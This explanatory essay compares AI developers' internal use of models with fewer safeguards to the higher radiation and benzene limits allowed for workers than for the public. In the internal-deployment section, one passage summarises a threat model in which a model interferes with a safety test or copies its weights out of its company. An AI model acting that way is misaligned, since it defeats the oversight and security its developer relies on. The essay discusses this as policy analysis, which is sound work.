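# Should AI safety requirements differ between internal users and the public?

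## What is being compared?

Safety rules for hazardous work often treat workers differently from the public. In the United States, for example, a radiation worker may legally receive 50 times the yearly dose allowed for a member of the public, according to limits listed by the Health Physics Society. A "double standard" here means allowing workers more exposure to a hazard, or more risk from it, than the public. The term need not imply that the practice is wrong.

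Employees of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can use models that the public cannot, and with fewer restrictions. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, report that these companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Staff may also use versions that lack the safety filters applied to outside customers.

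Restrictions on an AI model only partly resemble radiation limits. A radiation limit caps the dose a person's body receives, whereas a restriction on a model affects what the model will do, and the person affected may not be the one using it.

### Exposure, dose and risk

Exposure is how much of a hazard reaches a person, and risk is the probability and severity of the resulting harm. With radiation, equal exposures can carry different risks, because the harm from a given amount of energy depends on the type of radiation and the organ it hits. Regulators therefore use a measure called effective dose, which accounts for both in a single number.

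The method comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body whose 1977 recommendations US regulators largely adopted in 1991. As ICRPaedia's *Absorbed, Equivalent, and Effective Dose* explains it, the calculation starts from the absorbed dose, meaning the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. The unit is the gray, one joule per kilogram. Multiplying by a factor for the type of radiation gives the equivalent dose to an organ. Each organ then has a second factor for its sensitivity, and the effective dose is the sum over the whole body:

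effective dose = sum over all organs of (tissue factor × equivalent dose to that organ)

The unit of effective dose is the sievert, though millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert, are more common. Older American documents use the rem; 1 mSv is 0.1 rem. Because the tissue factors add up to 1, gamma rays that deposit 1 milligray evenly through the body give an effective dose of 1 mSv. If a single organ with a tissue factor of 0.1 receives 10 mSv and the rest of the body receives none, the effective dose is also 1 mSv. For regulatory purposes, the two exposures count as equally risky. A dose from inhaled dust can also be added to a dose from a machine across the room.

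Some radiation injuries, such as skin burns, occur only above a threshold dose, when radiation kills or disables enough cells in a tissue. Above that threshold, a larger dose causes a worse burn. According to ICRPaedia's *Effects of Exposure*, no injuries of this kind would be expected below an absorbed dose of 100 milligrays, and most thresholds are much higher. A regulator can prevent these injuries entirely by setting a dose limit below the threshold.

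Cancer, by contrast, can begin with a chance mutation in a cell. More radiation makes cancer more likely but not more severe. Specialists call such effects stochastic, and nobody has established a dose below which the risk is zero.

To set limits anyway, regulators rely on the linear no-threshold assumption that, at low doses, each extra millisievert adds the same small probability of cancer, all the way down to zero. According to ICRPaedia, an extra 200 mSv raises the risk of fatal cancer from the worldwide average of about 25 percent to about 26 percent. If the added risk is proportional to dose, 10 mSv adds about 1 chance in 2,000 and 1 mSv about 1 in 20,000. These figures are meant for planning, and the ICRP advises against multiplying tiny doses by large populations to predict a number of deaths.

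There is reliable evidence of increased cancer risk above 100 mSv, but the evidence is weaker at lower doses. According to *health effects*, a page by the Australian regulator ARPANSA, studies stop giving unequivocal results below a few tens of millisieverts. This is largely a statistical problem, because solid cancers alone kill about one American in five and a few additional cases are very hard to detect among so many. Cells also repair damaged DNA, which complicates the assumption that risk falls in a straight line from high doses to low ones.

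A presidential order of May 2025 required the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear assumption. The Commission's 2026 proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, would loosen several rules based on that assumption. But the Commission found no alternative model with scientific consensus behind it and proposed to keep using a linear one. It also cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv, less than a US radiation worker may legally receive in a year.

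On the linear assumption, a worker who receives 50 times the neighbour's dose runs 50 times the added risk of cancer, and regulators knowingly permit this. If cancer risk rose only above a threshold dose higher than both limits, the worker and the neighbour would be equally safe, and the gap between the limits would matter little morally.

The higher radiation limit depends on a person's role at the time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Health Physics Questions and Answers* gives the example of a nuclear power plant worker, who is not a member of the public while at work but is one during off-hours at home. Employment alone is not enough for the higher limit, because the Commission ties occupational dose to employment in which a person's "assigned duties involve exposure to radiation". The federal regulation, eCFR's *Dose limits for individual members of the public*, keeps the public's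 limit for visitors whom a plant admits to its controlled areas.

### Internal deployment and what staff do with it

Internal deployment, or internal use, means making an AI model available for work only inside the organisation that develops it, whether or not the organisation later releases it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it in nearly the same way in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Delaney and colleagues also include versions of an already released model that a company runs in-house with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. An internal user is a developer's employee or contractor who works with an internally deployed model.

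Much of the work staff give models is writing and reviewing code, including the code that trains the next model. Staff also use models for research, for security monitoring, and for building and running tests of what other models can do. Models also produce training data for later models, in the form of text or practice tasks. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, described heavy internal use "for coding, data generation, and other agentic use cases" in a risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model.

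An agentic model, or agent, is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions on computer systems. A chatbot asked about a failing program replies with advice, and a person decides whether to follow it. An agent given the same problem can open the files, change them, run the program and try again, perhaps for hours, with nobody approving each step. The damage it can do depends heavily on what it can access. Inside a developer, according to Delaney and colleagues, that may include training infrastructure, safety evaluation pipelines, security controls, proprietary code and the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer.

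Customers of a released model seldom have access to anything comparable. An internal model can therefore pose a different risk from its public counterpart even when the two are identical. Stix and colleagues distinguish between the model's safeguards and permissions, the people or other AI systems with privileged access to it, and the high-value work to which the company applies it. In April 2025 they also conceded that outsiders knew very little about how developers arrange any of this, though outsiders know more now.

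### Safeguards, and models without them

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a model less likely. One example is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards are outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who may log in, restricted permissions for agents, monitoring, and security against theft.

A safeguard can substantially change what a user gets from a model. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 has safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous material. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 except where the classifiers triggered, and there its scores dropped to around those of Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

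Developers also keep helpful-only models, versions without the training or filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. These are useful for testing, because a tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon learns little if it declines to answer. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic gave participants a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to see how much it improved their work on virology protocols. Anthropic also used such versions to measure the model's raw ability in influence operations. The lack of refusals also makes a helpful-only model attractive to anyone inside the company who wants dangerous help for purposes other than testing.

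Safeguards can also be weaker by accident, outside deliberate tests of this kind. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations than it intends.

AI risk has no standard unit like the millisievert for radiation dose, so we can say that an internal user has fewer safeguards than a customer, but not that the risk is 50 times greater. Counting safeguards can also mislead, because two testers using a helpful-only model on an isolated machine may endanger fewer people than a fully filtered agent that is allowed to edit the company's training code.

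### An example: Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the case with the clearest dates. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review of its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic had never done this before. It wrote in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, that the purpose was to gain assurance "against the model causing damage when interacting with internal infrastructure".

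The model passed, and an early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it six weeks later, on 7 April, but did not release it to the public. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Outside groups, including government organisations, had also tested it.

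For six weeks, Anthropic's staff had a model that the company had not announced, and after the announcement they had a model that it considered too dangerous to sell generally. The review before internal use was new, but it lasted only a day, compared with the six weeks before the announcement. This comparison is not entirely fair to Anthropic, because companies use such periods partly to test the model, and some testing requires using it.

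The time a model spends in internal use before release varies. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch in 2023. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues could establish only that METR, an outside evaluation group, had access for three weeks before release; OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Some models are never released. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes an August 2026 report from Anthropic that covers a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and meant for internal use only. Internal deployment of such a model can't be treated as a stage before release, because there is no later public version that would receive safeguards.

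### Protecting users and protecting everyone else

The phrase "safety requirements for internal users" combines two separate questions: how well the requirements protect the users themselves, and how well they protect everyone else from what the users and their models do.

Radiation law limits a worker's own exposure separately from the public's. The worker's limit applies to the dose the worker receives. The plant's operator has a separate duty and must ordinarily ensure that no member of the public receives more than 1 mSv a year from the plant. If a technician takes a job with a higher dose, the limit for the plant's neighbours does not change.

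AI safeguards are harder to sort because many are grouped under model safety but protect different people. A filter that hides graphic violence spares the person reading the screen. A refusal to explain how to make a pathogen more transmissible protects people who will never see the conversation. If a tester works with both switched off, the tester has accepted some unpleasant reading, but people outside the company who know nothing about the test have also lost a protection. Monitoring a coding agent protects the company's systems and whoever depends on them, and does little for the engineer who started it. Protecting those systems and people was also the stated aim of the review before Mythos Preview's internal release.

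Those outsiders are third parties, meaning people an activity can harm even though they neither take part in it nor agree to it. As with radiation, the label depends on what a person is doing. An accountant at an AI company who never works with its unreleased model is not an internal user of that model and could be a third party to it. So could an engineer at a rival firm who works all day with a different model.

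Delaney and colleagues organise their guide around two sources of danger from internal use: an insider who steals or misuses a model, and a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, for example by interfering with a safety test or copying its weights out of the company. The distinction matters when choosing a safeguard, because vetting staff may stop a thief but does nothing to correct a model that acts against an honest employee's instructions. They leave out ordinary mistakes, such as faulty code from a model given a task beyond its abilities, though they call these important too. Such mistakes can break something that other people rely on even when the employee is honest and the model has no hidden aim.

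## How much more radiation may a worker receive than the public, and why?

The ICRP recommends a yearly dose limit for radiation workers that is 20 times the limit for the public. Under American law, it is 50 times. The American ratio arose because the US regulator adopted one ICRP change and declined the next, not because anyone calculated it.

### How the limits developed

The earliest rules protected only workers. In 1928 the ICRP, then under another name, recommended shorter hours for medical staff who worked with radiation. The ICRP estimates in its 2007 recommendations that staff working those hours could still receive about 1,000 mSv a year. The aim was to prevent burns and other injuries that occur only above a certain dose, and the 1934 recommendations assumed a safe threshold about ten times today's yearly limit for workers.

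By 1954 there was evidence against that assumption. American radiologists had more cancer than expected, and the first signs of extra leukaemia had appeared among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. If no dose was certain to be safe, a limit could only set how much risk to permit. The ICRP therefore called for "every effort" to reduce exposure to the lowest possible level. It softened this to "as low as practicable" in 1959 and eventually, in 1973, to "as low as reasonably achievable", allowing for economic and social considerations. This is the ALARA principle, a duty to reduce doses even below the limit where that is reasonable.

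The public got its own limit in the same decade, as military and industrial uses of nuclear energy spread. The ICRP's 1956 recommendations amounted to 50 mSv a year for workers and 5 mSv for the public, a ratio of ten.

The ICRP cut the public's limit to 1 mSv a year in 1985. In 1990 it cut the workers' limit to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year, because new data on the atomic bomb survivors had raised its estimate of the cancer risk. It kept both limits in 2007.

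The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent the 1980s rewriting its rules and finished in 1991. The ICRP had lowered its public limit early enough for the NRC to adopt the change in the new rules. The NRC kept its worker limit at 50 mSv rather than adopt the ICRP's lower one, citing its regulatory experience. The US worker limit is therefore 50 times the public limit, as the ICRP's was during the five years between lowering its public limit and lowering its worker limit.

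The United States has since reconsidered the lower worker limit. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), the American delegation to one of its committees asked in 2009 how much the 1990 recommendations had cost to implement. In 2012 the NRC's staff proposed preparing the case for a lower limit, and the commissioners refused. The NRC dropped a wider revision of its radiation rules in 2016, after most commenters doubted that the safety benefits would justify the cost.

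### How the ICRP justified the first limits

The ICRP chose the limits of 50 and 5 mSv before it had quantified the cancer risk from radiation. It first did so in 1977, and used the estimate to check limits that had already been in force for 20 years.

For workers, the ICRP compared radiation with jobs known for high safety standards, in which on average no more than 1 worker in 10,000 died from the job each year. It estimated the risk of death from radiation at about 1 percent per sievert. Large groups of workers under the 50 mSv limit received about 5 mSv a year on average, which on this estimate carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, half the benchmark. A worker who received the full 50 mSv ran a risk of 1 in 2,000, five times the benchmark. The ICRP defended the limit on the grounds that ordinary industries also have some workers in unusually dangerous jobs, and that few radiation workers would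 stay near the limit for a whole career.

For the public, the ICRP looked at everyday risks that people can do little about, such as the risk of using public transport. It concluded that people accept about a tenth as much risk from these as they do from work. That is at most 1 death per 100,000 people a year, which corresponds to 1 mSv a year for life. The ICRP nevertheless left the public limit at 5 mSv a year. It reasoned that only a few people near each source would come close to that dose, and seldom for many years in a row, so the average member of the public would receive less than 0.5 mSv.

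The tenfold gap in risk thus matched the tenfold gap in the limits, but the limits were two decades older than the argument.

### The 1990 derivation

The ICRP changed its method for setting dose limits in 1990. It chose each limit so that continued exposure just above that limit would carry a risk that one could reasonably call "unacceptable" in normal circumstances, as Cool explains in *On what basis are the occupational dose limits set to be higher* on the Health Physics Society's website.

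For workers, it considered the dose that builds up over a working life. It judged that 1 sievert, with an added risk of about 5 percent, was the edge of what is acceptable. Over a 50-year career this gives the yearly limit:

20 mSv × 50 years = 1,000 mSv = 1 sievert, or about 5 percent

For the public, the ICRP combined two approaches. It made a similar judgment about what would be unacceptable for individuals in society as a whole, and it compared the possible limits with natural radiation. Leaving out radon, a radioactive gas whose level varies greatly from place to place, people receive about 1 mSv a year from natural sources. At high altitudes and in some geological areas they receive at least twice as much. The ICRP settled on 1 mSv a year. Over a 70-year life, and with the same risk per sievert:

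1 mSv × 70 years = 70 mSv = 0.07 sievert, or about 0.35 percent

A worker's yearly limit is 20 times the public's, but the lifetime total is only about 14 times as high, because a member of the public is exposed for more years. With the American worker limit, the lifetime total is about 36 times as high.

| Person | Dose per year | Years | Lifetime dose | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker at the ICRP limit | 20 mSv | 50 | 1,000 mSv | 5% |
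| Worker at the US limit | 50 mSv | 50 | 2,500 mSv | 12.5% |
| Average worker in the ICRP's 1977 figures | 5 mSv | 50 | 250 mSv | 1.25% |
| Member of the public at the limit | 1 mSv | 70 | 70 mSv | 0.35% |

An American worker who received the full legal dose every year would pass the ICRP's boundary of 1 sievert after 20 years.

The 5 percent is a judgment rather than the result of a formula. Cool says the judgment covers several attributes of the risk, and the ICRP accepts that such judgments might differ between societies. At the old limit of 50 mSv a year, with an estimated risk of 1 percent per sievert, a full career added a risk of about 2.5 percent. The limit then fell by a factor of 2.5, but the estimated risk per sievert rose by more than that. The risk that the ICRP tolerated for a worker at the limit therefore probably rose in 1990, though the two estimates may not count exactly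 the same harms.

The public's limit has no firmer basis. According to Cool, the ICRP's calculations gave "no easy basis for a judgment", and even 5 mSv a year would change death rates very little. The comparison with natural radiation, which helped to settle the figure, is appealing because an extra millisievert is about what a person might receive by moving to the mountains. But on the linear assumption an extra millisievert adds the same risk whatever the background, and the existence of a natural risk doesn't show that a company may impose another of the same size. The ICRP had written in 1977 that differences in natural radiation were no reason to change the acceptable level of man-made exposure. Workers also live with the same background as everyone else, so although the comparison can explain why the public's limit is low, it can't explain why theirs should be higher.

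### What people actually receive

Few workers come near their limit. The average dose in 1977 was a tenth of the limit, and the NRC wrote in 2026 that workers "rarely approach even small fractions" of the limits, because of employers' efforts to keep doses down. Since 1991, American rules have let an employer expose a worker to up to twice the yearly limit in exceptional circumstances, but no employer has ever reported doing so.

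Members of the public receive doses even further below their limit than workers do. The US Environmental Protection Agency studied releases into the air from 412 facilities that handle radioactive material. The highest yearly dose these releases gave anyone outside was no more than 0.01 mSv at most facilities and no more than 0.1 mSv at any of them.

The average worker's 5 mSv is 500 times the public figure of 0.01 mSv. The comparison is rough because the worker figure is from the 1970s and the public figure leaves out other routes of exposure, but it suggests that the real gap could be much wider than the legal one. It also means that the limits are a poor guide to the risks workers usually bear, which depend more on how far employers keep doses below the limit, and therefore on ALARA.

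### The reasons officials give

When the public's limit was still a tenth of the workers', officials gave several reasons for the difference. The public includes children, and its members do not choose to be exposed. Nobody selects, supervises or monitors them, and they already bear the risks of their own jobs. Officials did not cite extra pay for radiation workers as a reason.

The ICRP's 2007 recommendations put more weight on who benefits. They group planned doses into bands, with up to 1 mSv for people who get little or no direct benefit from the source, although society may. The band from 1 to 20 mSv is for people who do benefit, and who in planned situations should also receive training and individual dose checks. This band includes workers, but also people who care for a patient after treatment with radioactive drugs, who are often family members rather than employees.

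Only some of these reasons affected the dose limits. Choice affected them at least indirectly in 1977, because the ICRP compared workers' risks with those in other jobs and the public's risks with those "that an individual can modify to only a small degree". The tenfold difference came from these comparisons. In 1990, the public's lack of choice may have influenced the judgment about what society would find unacceptable, but nobody gave it a separate value.

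Accounting for children explains only a small part of the 20-fold difference between the limits for workers and the public. The public's lifetime total covers 70 years because exposure can begin at birth, and the ICRP has separate risk estimates for a workforce and for a population of all ages. In 1977, however, it found that the age differences had too little effect on the relative risks to different organs to need separate weights for the two groups.

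The 1990 calculation of the public limit does not take account of selection, supervision or monitoring, so it would still give 1 mSv if every neighbour of a nuclear plant wore a dose badge. Monitoring might separately justify a safety margin for the public, because an employer can measure a worker's dose and step in before it reaches the limit, while a neighbour's dose is usually an estimate. But the NRC points out that the estimates already lean high. For releases from a power plant, the operator calculates the dose to a hypothetical person who eats, drinks and spends time near the site in whatever way gives the greatest exposure. Lowering the limit as well would allow for the same uncertainty twice.

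The argument from other jobs is the weakest. If risk rises linearly with dose, a millisievert adds as much risk for a roofer as for a librarian. The roofer's other dangers would matter if radiation law capped the total risk a person may bear, but it does not. The ICRP even advises regulators not to add together the doses a person receives as a worker, a patient and a member of the public.

So the official list is mostly a defense of a gap that the ICRP reached by other means. The reasons for keeping the gap can still be sound, even if the ICRP first chose it on weaker grounds. But nobody can say how much of the factor of 20, or 50, is due to consent or supervision.

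### Who counts as a worker

The higher limit applies to workers, whom the ICRP defines as employed people with "recognised rights and duties" in radiation protection, so it doesn't cover everyone with a job at a nuclear site. The ICRP counts only doses at work for which management can reasonably be held responsible. Airline crews qualify because of the cosmic radiation they receive in flight, but even frequent passengers do not.

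The Nuclear Regulatory Commission classifies people by their assigned duties. It tells operators in its guidance that most of an organisation's workers may count as members of the public. These workers don't need radiation training, and their employer must keep their exposure under the public's limit.

The agency has applied this to several people who might be on the grounds of a nuclear plant but outside the restricted areas: secretaries in the administrative building, construction workers building a second reactor, workers at a neighbouring fossil-fuel plant and a pregnant taxi driver. The public's limit applies to all of them because their duties don't involve radiation.

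However, some plants' turbines give off radiation that reaches nearby buildings. If this is likely to take the secretaries, construction workers or fossil-plant workers over the public's limit, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises the operator to consider treating their doses as occupational and to meet the requirements for workers. The taxi driver remains a member of the public. When someone asked how the size of a dose could determine whether it was occupational, since the definition mentions no amount, the agency repeated its reading of "assigned duties".

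The advice would protect the secretaries in one way, by giving them the training and monitoring that workers get. But it also means that people can move into the group with the higher limit because they are about to exceed the lower one, even though their work has not changed and they have not volunteered for anything.

### The petitions to end the gap

In February 2015 the NRC received three petitions asking it to stop basing its rules on the linear no-threshold model. Among other things, they asked it to double the workers' limit to 100 mSv a year, raise the public's limit to the same level, drop ALARA, and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. The petitioners relied on hormesis, the hypothesis that small doses of radiation are good for people.

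The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence that hormesis was a valid basis for protection rules, and noted that no authoritative national or international scientific body supported using it that way. In response to the complaint that ALARA was too expensive, the NRC said the rule only required operators to take reasonable measures, not to reach the lowest possible dose.

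### The proposal to drop ALARA

Five years later, the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its rules while keeping the linear assumption. It published the proposal on 15 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The proposal would not change the general limits for workers and the public.

The NRC would replace ALARA with what it calls a graded approach, in which particular doses trigger particular duties. Employers would still have to train workers who may receive more than 1 mSv in a year and monitor those who may receive more than 5 mSv. Draft guidance would let employers weigh the cost of any further protective measure against the dose it prevents. A measure would be worth buying if it cost no more than $5,200, in 2014 dollars, for each 10 mSv it prevented across all the people exposed. For example, a shield that spared ten workers 1 mSv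 each would be worth buying at $5,000 but not at $6,000. Given the NRC's risk figures, this limit works out to about $10 million per cancer death prevented.

The NRC complains that ALARA has no stopping point. An inspector can always ask whether a dose might be a little lower, and operators, worried about penalties, adopt whatever measure is available. Some spend far more than others to avoid the same dose, and the NRC says the industry's own spending benchmarks are generally well above the agency's figure. The agency maintains that it is restoring ALARA's original meaning. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters, "We're just removing the ambiguity," as quoted in McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*.

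This argument has some merit, because a duty to be reasonable is hard to enforce consistently and money spent on avoiding trivial doses could do more good elsewhere. But the savings the NRC has quantified are modest, about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, though it expects others it could not quantify.

The objection is that doses may rise towards the limits. The NRC expects its remaining rules and the industry's habits to prevent this, and existing operators could keep their current programmes. However, if operators now spend more than $5,200 to avoid each 10 mSv and the guidance allows them to stop at that figure, those who stop will let workers' doses rise, though the NRC would regard the increase as reasonable.

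It would also weaken the original case for the workers' limit. In 1977 the ICRP called 50 mSv acceptable because the average worker received a tenth of it. It warned that the average risk could rise substantially if employers planned their work so that many people came close to the limit, and that this would be acceptable only after a careful weighing of costs and benefits. McDermott also reports the NRC's assurance that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. That is plausible for the public, but a worker at the limit would in little more than two years pass 100 mSv, the level above which the evidence of extra cancers is reliable.

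The American Nuclear Society's *Don’t scrap ALARA—modernize it* sees problems with ALARA but argues for reforming it rather than abolishing it. It also reports that the US Department of Energy, which has its own radiation rules, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement.

Other parts of the proposal would change the gap between workers and the public. An employer could let a worker exceed the yearly limit, up to 100 mSv, by drawing on any part of the limit the worker had not used over five years. The employer would have to tell the worker the purpose and the risks, and could not do this for minors or women who had declared a pregnancy. The NRC reasons that the yearly limit is only part of an acceptable lifetime dose, so low doses in some years can offset a high dose in another. The ICRP also averages over five years, but it allows 100 mSv for the whole period. Under the proposal,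 an American worker could receive that much in one year and up to 250 mSv over five.

The NRC would let operators apply, case by case, for public limits above 1 mSv. Some can already do so under the existing rules, but only up to 5 mSv, a ceiling the NRC would remove. Its argument is strongest for visitors and delivery drivers on a plant's own land, because the 1 mSv limit assumes a lifetime of exposure and they are there only briefly. The argument fails for neighbours outside the fence, who may well spend decades there. The NRC would ask for a more detailed analysis in such cases, and expects to approve higher doses mainly where they are temporary or affect few people. Carers of patients who cannot yet leave hospital could receive 20 mSv for each course of treatment, up from 5 mSv, on the grounds that their presence helps the patient and that they knowingly consent.

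A separate change would raise the NRC's standard for a neighbour's dose from airborne releases from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. The agency calculates that 70 years of exposure at the current level adds a fatal cancer risk of about 0.04 percent, compared with about 0.09 percent at the proposed level.

The proposal was still pending in late August 2026, when Brumfiel (2026) reported on it for American public radio in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. The NRC had said in July that it expected to finish the rule within months, but it does not appear to have announced a final version since.

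## How much more chemical risk may a worker bear, and why?

Benzene, a solvent and petrol ingredient, causes leukaemia. An American worker exposed to benzene at the legal limit faces roughly 16 to 54 times the maximum cancer risk that regulators ordinarily let a factory impose on a neighbour. Nobody chose that ratio, because two agencies regulate chemicals under different laws. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the public, and their figures need converting before they can be compared. For radiation, one agency sets both limits in the same unit.

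### What OSHA must prove

An occupational exposure limit is the highest concentration of a chemical that an employer may allow in workplace air, usually averaged over eight hours. A 1970 law requires OSHA to set the limit that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health, even after a working life of exposure.

OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits* (2014) describes what courts require of OSHA when it sets a new exposure limit. OSHA must first show that workers face a significant risk and that the limit would substantially reduce it. It must then show that the limit is feasible, meaning that typical firms could meet it in most of their operations with technology that exists or that they could reasonably develop. Feasibility also requires that the cost not threaten the industry's survival or competitive structure, but a limit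 can be feasible even if some companies cannot afford it.

The first requirement comes from a dispute over benzene. In 1978 OSHA cut the workplace exposure limit from 10 parts per million to 1. Most of the evidence on leukaemia came from much higher exposures, but OSHA presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe and aimed for the lowest level industry could achieve. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over 45 years that would be at most 15 deaths, or 1 worker in 2,000. OSHA rejected the estimate without making clear whether it expected more deaths or thought two were enough to justify the rule.

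The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could act, though he added that this requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well take steps to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour.

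Only two other justices joined that passage, and the example did not specify a period of exposure. OSHA nevertheless based its practice on the example. As a general policy, it treats one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant. It has also suggested that a risk of about six in a million could be significant.

OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) brought back the 1 ppm limit, this time with an estimate of the risk. OSHA predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at that limit, according to *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in the industrial hygiene magazine The Synergist. That is ten times the level OSHA calls clearly significant, but OSHA did not set a lower limit because of feasibility. NIOSH, the government's research agency for workplace health, recommended 0.1 ppm. If risk is proportional to exposure, that would have cut OSHA's estimate to about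 1 death per 1,000 workers.

*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates that exposures above 1 ppm during the delay, from 1978 to 1987, would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. The range is wide because the risk estimates were uncertain.

### What EPA accepts for the public

EPA's method for the public comes from another benzene rule, which covers benzene that escapes into outdoor air from chemical plants, storage tanks and similar sources. In a 1987 case about vinyl chloride, a federal appeals court had ruled that EPA must first decide, on health grounds alone, what risk is acceptable. The agency may consider cost only afterward, when deciding how much further to reduce the risk.

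EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) presumes that a source is acceptable if the most exposed neighbour's lifetime cancer risk is no higher than about 1 in 10,000. EPA then tries to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million. The most exposed neighbour is an imaginary person who breathes the highest outdoor concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years. EPA treats 1 in 10,000 as a benchmark rather than a rigid line, and may reject a lower risk if, for example, many people would face it.

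Within that range, EPA considers cost. Around plants that make ethylbenzene and styrene, the highest risk was about 2 in 100,000. Further controls would have cost $200,000 a year and cut emissions by less than 1 percent, so EPA required none. For benzene storage tanks, the highest risk could have been as much as 4 in 10,000. EPA ordered controls that it expected to lower that risk to 3 in 100,000.

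OSHA's marker of 1 in 1,000 is ten times EPA's upper figure of 1 in 10,000 and a thousand times its lower figure of 1 in 1,000,000, but these ratios understate how much more risk a worker may bear. EPA's upper figure works as a ceiling that cost alone cannot justify exceeding. OSHA's marker is a level at which the agency may clearly start to act, and the risk that remains afterwards can exceed 1 in 1,000 if industry cannot feasibly reduce it further.

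### Benzene worked through

OSHA's limit is in parts per million, while EPA's estimates use micrograms per cubic metre of air. EPA converts between them with the molecular weight of benzene, 78.11, and the volume that a standard quantity of gas occupies at room temperature, 24.45 litres:

1 ppm × 78.11 ÷ 24.45 = 3.195 milligrams, or about 3,195 micrograms, per cubic metre

EPA associates a lifetime leukaemia risk of 1 in 10,000 with breathing benzene constantly from birth at 13 to 45 micrograms per cubic metre. The worker's limit is about 70 to 250 times as high, but this ratio overstates the difference in risk because a worker is exposed only on shift.

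To compare the two, we can spread the worker's exposure over a whole life. EPA assumes that an adult breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day, 10 of them during a working shift. Counting air rather than hours matters here, because it attributes half the day's benzene to a shift that takes up a third of the day. The worker is also there on perhaps 250 days a year, which is five days a week with two weeks off, and for 45 years of a 70-year life:

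3,195 × 10/20 × 250/365 × 45/70 = about 700 micrograms per cubic metre

EPA's own conversions use five days a week, with no holidays. Using the same schedule here would raise the result to about 730, so the choice makes little difference.

Time at work therefore accounts for a factor of about 4.5. The remaining gap is a factor of 16 if EPA's higher concentration is right and 54 if the lower one is. A worker who spends a full career at the limit has an added leukaemia risk of 1.5 to 5.5 in 1,000, which is lower than OSHA's 1987 estimate of 10 in 1,000 but still above OSHA's marker.

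Slavin (2017), a safety specialist, points out in *NY Times Op-Ed*, a post to a chemical safety mailing list, that workers also have time to recover between shifts. Recovery could matter a great deal for a chemical that causes harm only above some level in the body. It doesn't affect this calculation, which assumes that risk depends on the total amount of benzene a person breathes.

Like the radiation limits, EPA's estimate assumes that risk falls in a straight line from high exposures to low ones, and that assumption matters more than any of the other inputs. EPA reviewed 96 calculations that applied different models and reconstructions of past exposure to the same group of rubber workers. The lowest estimate puts the risk of breathing 1 ppm for an entire lifetime at less than 1 in 10,000. If that is right, a worker at OSHA's limit would already be within EPA's ceiling. EPA found no good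 scientific basis for choosing a model that gives such a low estimate. It kept the straight line as a default, and cited evidence that benzene might be more dangerous at low levels than a straight line suggests.

The comparison also pairs a legal limit with a risk benchmark. EPA's 1989 rule controls tanks and equipment and does not cap benzene in outdoor air at 45 micrograms. Most workers also do not spend 45 years at 1 ppm. The study of the delay used figures for 238,000 workers exposed to benzene and estimated that only about 10,000 people were above 1 ppm. The calculation therefore compares the risks the two agencies are prepared to allow, not the risks typical workers and neighbours face.

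### Why the rest of the gap exists

Feasibility is the main reason workers may be exposed to more benzene than the public. A worker may stand beside a leaking valve, while wind dilutes the benzene before it reaches nearby houses, so achieving the same concentration costs far more inside the plant. NIOSH representatives told an OSHA hearing that they had taken the 1 ppm figure from earlier work on vinyl chloride, where it was about the lowest level that fairly simple instruments could detect. They also worried that a lower limit would require employers to remove benzene already present in ordinary air, which reached 0.5 ppm in some places.

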